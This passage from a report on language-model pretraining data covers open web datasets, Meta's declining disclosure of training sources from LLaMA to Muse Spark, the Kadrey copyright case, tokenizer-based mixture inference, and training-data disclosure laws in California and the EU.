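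RedPajama-V2 also showed that CCNet's groups were no longer equal in size, with 72% of the English documents in the tail instead of a third. The most likely reason is that the team used perplexity cut-offs set on older web data. The share of the web covered by "head and middle" can therefore vary widely with the source of the cut-offs, which is another uncertainty for anyone copying LLaMA.

RefinedWeb (2023), the web data used to train Falcon, and Hugging Face's FineWeb (2024) departed further from LLaMA's approach. Both contain only web pages, with no separate portions for books or Wikipedia. Their developers extracted the text from the original HTML, whereas CCNet starts from text Common Crawl has already extracted. They also looked for near-copies of whole documents as well as exact repeats.

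Weber and colleagues compared such datasets by training a 468-million-parameter model on 100 billion tokens from each. Each score is an average over ten tasks. The Gopher rules in the second row, which DeepMind developed for an earlier model, are simple tests for repetition and unnatural text.

| Web data | Average score |
|---|---|
| RefinedWeb | 37.9 |
| RedPajama-V2, one snapshot, near-copies removed and Gopher rules applied | 37.6 |
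| FineWeb | 36.5 |
| RedPajama-V2, one snapshot, unfiltered | 36.4 |
| Dolma 1.7, Common Crawl part | 36.0 |
| C4 | 35.8 |
| RedPajama-V1, Common Crawl part | 35.6 |

The reconstruction of LLaMA's web data came last, behind even an unfiltered snapshot. RedPajama-V2 uses the same ready-made text and came close to RefinedWeb after simple filtering (second row), which suggests that the text wasn't the main problem.

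But the ranking is less reliable than it looks. About half the gap between RedPajama-V1 and RefinedWeb comes from PubMedQA, a test of questions about medical research, where the score was 40.6 for RedPajama-V1 and 52.2 for RefinedWeb. Without that test, RedPajama-V1 would be slightly ahead of C4. Models this small also do little better than chance on some tasks. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam where guessing would score 25, every model scored between 24.4 and 27.0.

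The RedPajama-V1 model did better on perplexity, scoring 18.7 on held-out text from The Pile, compared with 19.1 for RefinedWeb and 29.5 for C4. LLaMA's filter may have selected text that helps a model predict varied writing but doesn't help it much on multiple-choice tests.

The team ran a smaller comparison with 1.6-billion-parameter models, each trained on 350 billion tokens. RefinedWeb scored 52.0, while RedPajama-V2 scored 50.0 after the team removed near-copies and applied the Gopher rules and the reference classifier. These models were still far below the scale of LLaMA-7B, and the team did not repeat the test with RedPajama-V1.

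### Open web data in 2026

Hall (2026), in *There is no posttraining data commons*, writes that large AI companies seem to have moved to their own web crawlers, while open projects still depend on Common Crawl. These projects now combine datasets that others have already cleaned, choosing the proportions by experiment, and rarely start from the raw snapshots.

One outside group is Marin, an open project to train language models. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes its data pipeline, Datakit. For Marin's latest large run, Datakit started with 152 open datasets containing 25.25 trillion tokens. It first removes duplicates across all the datasets, which came to 2.13 trillion tokens in that run. This addresses a weakness of LLaMA's mix, in which the same page could occur in both C4 and the CCNet data. Datakit then deletes documents that share a run of 13 words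 with a benchmark, so that the model can't memorize the answers.

Datakit next sorts the remaining documents into 40 topics and five quality levels, giving 200 groups. To decide how often to sample from each, the Marin team trained just over 1,000 small models on different mixtures. They fitted a formula that predicts benchmark performance from the proportions and used it to guide the final mix. Marin has published its code and the results of these small training runs, whereas Meta's researchers published seven percentages without explaining how they chose them.

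Even this dataset isn't exactly reproducible. Marin downloads each source from its original publisher, so later users can't get text that a publisher has withdrawn. Held accepts this because it leaves creators in control of their data. RedPajama lost its books in much the same way.

Better data can save a lot of computing power, at least for small models. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models on combinations of public datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2025. Newer data made training 12.0 times as efficient, compared with 3.7 times for newer designs. Each model used at most $10^{19}$ arithmetic operations, about 1/4,000 of what LLaMA-7B's training took. They warn that careful selection may matter less for large models, which have more capacity to learn from poorer text and need more text overall.

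That need for volume has changed how developers filter. *Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues) reports that the strictest filters of 2024, including DCLM's, remove about 90% of the data, which leaves too little for training runs of 15 trillion tokens. Nvidia's alternative dataset, described in the paper, combines several classifiers, relies less on fixed rules and adds text rephrased by a language model. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a recent family of open models, says the developers used later versions of Nvidia's dataset and kept only the better-rated parts. About three quarters of the tokens they kept were synthetic: rephrased pages, translations, and questions and answers generated from web documents. LLaMA's web portion, by contrast, consisted of original text from Common Crawl, minus what the filters removed.

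*Generative Curation Yields Bigger and Better Data for Pretraining LLMs* (Liang, December 2026) replaced both text extraction and filtering with a language model. Given a page's raw HTML and a written description of useful training data, the model either produces clean text or rejects the page. From the same pool of Common Crawl pages, this method yielded 13.5 times as many tokens as DCLM's and 1.3 times as many as Nemotron-CC's. Models trained on the resulting data also predicted test text better than those trained on either alternative.

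Running a large model on every web page would take too much compute, so a faster version of the method passes pages through three small models, the first of them a fastText classifier like the one in LLaMA's pipeline. Together they make the same decision as the large model on 94.6% of documents. Liang used them to build Atlantic-CC, a dataset of 17.1 trillion tokens, about 20 times the size of LLaMA's Common Crawl portion. The largest model tested had 2.9 billion parameters, less than half the size of LLaMA-7B, so the advantage at larger scales is still unknown.

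## What Meta disclosed about later models, and why it disclosed less

Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, five months after LLaMA, without a table of training data sources. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) compares the two model families side by side, but it refers readers to the earlier paper for LLaMA's training data and describes the newer models' data only as "a new mix of publicly available online data".

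Meta trained Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens, about 40% more than LLaMA, with "more robust data cleaning" and extra weight on the most factual sources. The Llama 2 paper gives less detail than the LLaMA paper about where the text came from, and it doesn't name those factual sources or explain how the cleaning changed. It does add that Meta used no data from its own products, tried to remove sites with a lot of personal information about private individuals, and measured the share of English in the finished dataset (89.7%).

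### From Llama 3 to Muse Spark Open

In their 2024 report on Llama 3, Meta's researchers described their web filters at length but didn't list their data sources. They trained the largest model on 15.6 trillion tokens and gave the data mix by type of content: about 50% general knowledge, 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% multilingual text. These shares can't be compared with LLaMA's, because a page from Common Crawl could belong to any of the four types. Meta wrote in the April 2024 model card that the data included nothing from its users.

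When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it reported in the model card that it had trained Scout on about 40 trillion tokens and Maverick on about 22 trillion, counting images as well as text. The data came from public sources, licensing deals and Meta's own services, including public Facebook and Instagram posts and people's conversations with the Meta AI assistant.

Muse Spark, the first of a new family of models, followed on April 8, 2026. Meta's announcement, *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), reports that the company worked with over 1,000 physicians to curate health data, but it names no source. Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which EU law requires, gives a little more information. It lists more than 10 trillion tokens each for text, for images and video, and for audio. That is the top range on the form, so the true figures could be far higher.

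In October 2026, Meta released a version of Muse Spark with downloadable weights. The announcement, *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), covers benchmarks, Apple hardware and the license, but not training data.

| Model | Training tokens | Named sources | Shares | Cleaning method | Data from Meta's users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 1.4 trillion | Seven | By source | Described | None listed |
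| Llama 2 | 2 trillion | None | None | "More robust" than LLaMA's | Excluded |
| Llama 3 | 15.6 trillion | No list | By type of content | Described at length | Excluded, per the April 2024 card |
| Llama 4 | 22 or 40 trillion | Only Meta's own services | None | Not described | Included |
| Muse Spark | Over 10 trillion per type of data | Only Meta's own services | None | General terms only | Included |
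| Muse Spark Open (announcement) | Not given | None | None | Not described | Not addressed |

Meta's source descriptions after LLaMA don't name Common Crawl, so they don't show whether Meta kept using it. Meta cited CCNet as a model for Llama 3's deduplication, but that method works on any web text, not just Common Crawl. Meta also has its own crawler for AI training, Meta-ExternalAgent, and reported in the Muse Spark summary that it used crawlers and publicly available datasets. Its web text could therefore come from Common Crawl, its own crawls or both.

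### How the Transparency Index scored Meta

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a project of researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores AI developers on 100 one-point indicators. In the first edition, in 2023, Meta had the top score, 54, with Llama 2. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) ranked Meta last among the six companies assessed in all three editions. Its score had fallen by 29 points, about half, since 2024.

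The criteria changed in 2025, which probably explains part of the drop. But Amazon, Anthropic and Google faced the same change and lost only 2 to 6 points, and OpenAI lost 14. Meta's disclosures had evidently worsened relative to its competitors'.

Twenty of the 2025 indicators concern data. Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report*, from the university's Center for Research on Foundation Models, gives Meta five of those points for Llama 4:

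| Group | Meta's score | What earned points | Examples of what was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data acquisition | 4 of 12 | Methods of acquisition; crawler name and opt-out; sources of user data; notice to users | The five largest public datasets; licensed sources; synthetic data |
| Data processing | 0 of 3 | Nothing | Cleaning methods, their purpose and how Meta applied them |
| Data properties | 1 of 5 | Total size | Languages; types of website or content; enough detail to replicate the data |

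The point for total size was generous, since the criterion asks for a breakdown by type of data and Meta gave one combined figure per model. The researchers' sample answer for the indicator on public datasets names The Pile and Common Crawl, so the first LLaMA paper would have met that criterion.

### What the Kadrey lawsuit revealed

The authors Richard Kadrey, Sarah Silverman and Christopher Golden sued Meta for copyright infringement in a federal court in California on July 7, 2023. Their complaint relied on the LLaMA paper's mention of Books3 and on the paper about The Pile, which traced Books3 to Bibliotik, a site for sharing pirated books. The plaintiffs could therefore use published papers to argue that Meta had copied their books, before they had seen any internal documents.

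The plaintiffs' central claim, that Meta infringed copyright by copying books for training, went ahead, but Judge Vince Chhabria dismissed most of their other claims in November 2023. In its answer to the complaint, Meta admitted using parts of Books3 to train both LLaMA and Llama 2. The Llama 2 paper had not mentioned Books3.

The plaintiffs later obtained internal messages about LibGen, a much larger collection of pirated books and papers. According to a memo quoted in filings unsealed in early 2025, Meta's AI team had approval to use LibGen for Llama 3 after an escalation to "MZ", apparently Mark Zuckerberg. Sony Theakanath, a product director, proposed in an email ways to reduce the legal risk, including removing files clearly marked as pirated and not disclosing that Meta had trained on LibGen.

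Meta had asked the court to keep much of this material sealed. Chhabria refused, writing that the request was meant to avoid bad publicity rather than to protect business information from competitors.

On June 25, 2025, Chhabria ruled that training Llama on the books of the 13 authors then in the case was fair use, an exception to copyright. The authors had not presented enough evidence that Llama harmed the market for their books. Chhabria stressed that the ruling applied only to these authors and did not make Meta's training lawful in general. He thought that in many cases, better evidence that AI-generated books were flooding the market would defeat a fair-use defense. The ruling also left open a separate claim that Meta had distributed pirated books to others while downloading them through a file-sharing network. Publishers have also sued Meta over AI training, including Entrepreneur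 Media, which publishes *Entrepreneur* magazine, in November 2025.

### Competition, copyright or privacy?

No known public document explains why Meta dropped the source table from the Llama 2 paper. The closest thing to an official reason is in Meta's FAQ for Llama developers, where the company said it was withholding its data mixes for competitive reasons.

This is plausible. Meta said it could train Muse Spark to the level of Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the computing power, and it credited better data curation along with changes to the model's design and optimization. A competitor could save a lot of money by copying these methods.

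But competition doesn't explain the Llama 3 report very well. Meta published much of the information about its filters and mixing proportions, which would have been useful to a competitor. It withheld the names of the sources, which are less secret among AI companies but very useful to a copyright holder. For Llama 4, Meta also withheld the cleaning methods, which fits the competitive explanation better.

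The evidence for a copyright motive is more direct, though narrower. Theakanath's email shows that at least one manager proposed hiding a source to reduce legal risk. But the email concerns LibGen and doesn't explain why Meta also stopped naming sources such as Wikipedia or Common Crawl. Meta may have thought it safer to publish no list because an incomplete one would have drawn attention to what was missing, but this is only an inference.

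Meta released Llama 2 on July 18, 2023, eleven days after Kadrey and the others sued. Meta's researchers had probably written most of the paper before the lawsuit, so it is unlikely to be why they dropped the table. They could still have anticipated such a case, especially as Llama 2's license allowed commercial use and LLaMA's did not. The financial risk has since become clearer. Wan and colleagues note that Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle a similar lawsuit.

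Privacy is the least convincing explanation for dropping the table. It is a good reason not to publish the training text, which can contain personal information, but naming Common Crawl as a source doesn't reveal anyone's personal information. Meta has also been most specific about the data that raises the greatest privacy concerns, its own users' posts and conversations, probably because European privacy law requires companies to tell people how their data is used.

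### What a tokenizer can reveal

Outsiders can learn something about undisclosed data from a model's tokenizer. Developers usually build tokenizers with byte-pair encoding, which starts with single characters or bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighboring pair into a new token. The order of the merges depends on the text used to build the tokenizer, and anyone who downloads the tokenizer can see that order.

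Suppose a tokenizer's text consists only of English prose and computer code. The pair "t" and "h" occurs 10 times per thousand characters in prose and 2 times in code, while two spaces in a row occur 0 times in prose and 12 times in code. If the tokenizer merged "th" first, that pair must have been at least as common overall. With $a$ as the share of prose:

$$10a + 2(1-a) \ge 12(1-a)$$

This gives $a \ge 0.5$, so at least half of the text was prose. In *Data Mixture Inference* (2024), Hayase, Liu and colleagues combined thousands of such conditions to estimate the shares of many languages and types of text.

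Hayase and colleagues' analysis of LLaMA's tokenizer confirmed the languages Meta had listed but gave a different mix of domains from the published table. The table could still be accurate, because developers can build a tokenizer from different text than they use to train the model. Llama 3's developers, for example, extended a tokenizer from OpenAI, and the researchers estimated that 48% of the text behind the extension was multilingual, compared with only 8% of the model's training mix. The developers presumably favored languages other than English so that the new tokens would cover them well.

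Llama 2 has the same tokenizer as LLaMA, so this method can't reveal anything about its new data mix. The method also works only for categories that researchers can supply samples of. It can separate code from French, but it would be poor at distinguishing a Common Crawl page from the same page fetched by Meta's crawler.

Downloadable weights allow other tests. For example, Cheng and colleagues tested LLaMA to find which year's version of Wikipedia it had learned best. None of these methods can reconstruct a list of sources with each one's exact share of the training data.

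### What the law now requires

California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI systems to publish documentation about their training data by January 1, 2026, and again for each later release. According to AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)*, the required details include the sources, the types of content and any modifications. But Parker points out in *California's AB 2013 requires generative AI data disclosure by January 1, 2026* that the law asks only for "high-level" information without defining the term, and that it provides no compliance mechanism.

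Meta has a general page on its training data whose headings closely follow the law's list, although the page doesn't mention the law. It covers all of Meta's generative AI, including the models Meta releases for others to use. Meta writes that it generally trains models on "trillions of tokens", and says that whether the data is under copyright depends on the nature of the data and the applicable law. Meta names no dataset there, and nothing on the page distinguishes Llama 3's data from Muse Spark's.

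The EU's requirements are more specific. Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of their training content. One purpose of the summary is to help people exercise their rights, including copyright, according to *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026). Developers must use an official template, in which they name large public datasets. They must also list the websites that supplied the most data, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Open-source models need a summary too, according to Mondaq's *European Commission releases mandatory template for public disclosure of AI training data*.

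Meta has more time for its Llama models. Mishcon de Reya's *GPAI model guidance and training data templates published by Commission* gives August 2, 2027 as the deadline for models that were on the EU market before August 2, 2025. Developers of these older models can also state that information is unavailable, or would take disproportionate effort to provide, if they justify the claim.

Muse Spark came out after the cutoff, so Meta had to publish a summary for it. In the space for large public datasets, Meta repeated the general description from the Llama 4 model card. Where the template asks for the most relevant domain names, Meta referred readers to a page about its web crawlers. It used the same sentence to describe the text, the images and video, and the audio. It gave June 2026 as the latest date of data collection, two months after the model's release, so the summary presumably also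 covers later training.

The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, grades these documents. Its *Muse Spark* (2026) gave the summary 86% for transparency about user data, 32% for public data sources and 16% for synthetic and other data. The overall grades were C for transparency and D+ for usefulness.

Two other large developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, did about as well as Meta. AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* lists the same two grades for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, and C+ and D+ for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Apertus, an open Swiss model, received A and A+. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 and 3.5 models received B and C+, so a large company can disclose more than Meta does.

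As of December 2, 2026, the lab had also graded summaries for two other Meta models, Muse Image and Muse Glimmer. It listed no separate summary for Muse Spark Open but did not count it among the 46 models whose summaries it considered missing. Enforcement began on August 2, 2026, and fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The lab cites a Euractiv report that the EU's AI Office is investigating whether developers' summaries comply.
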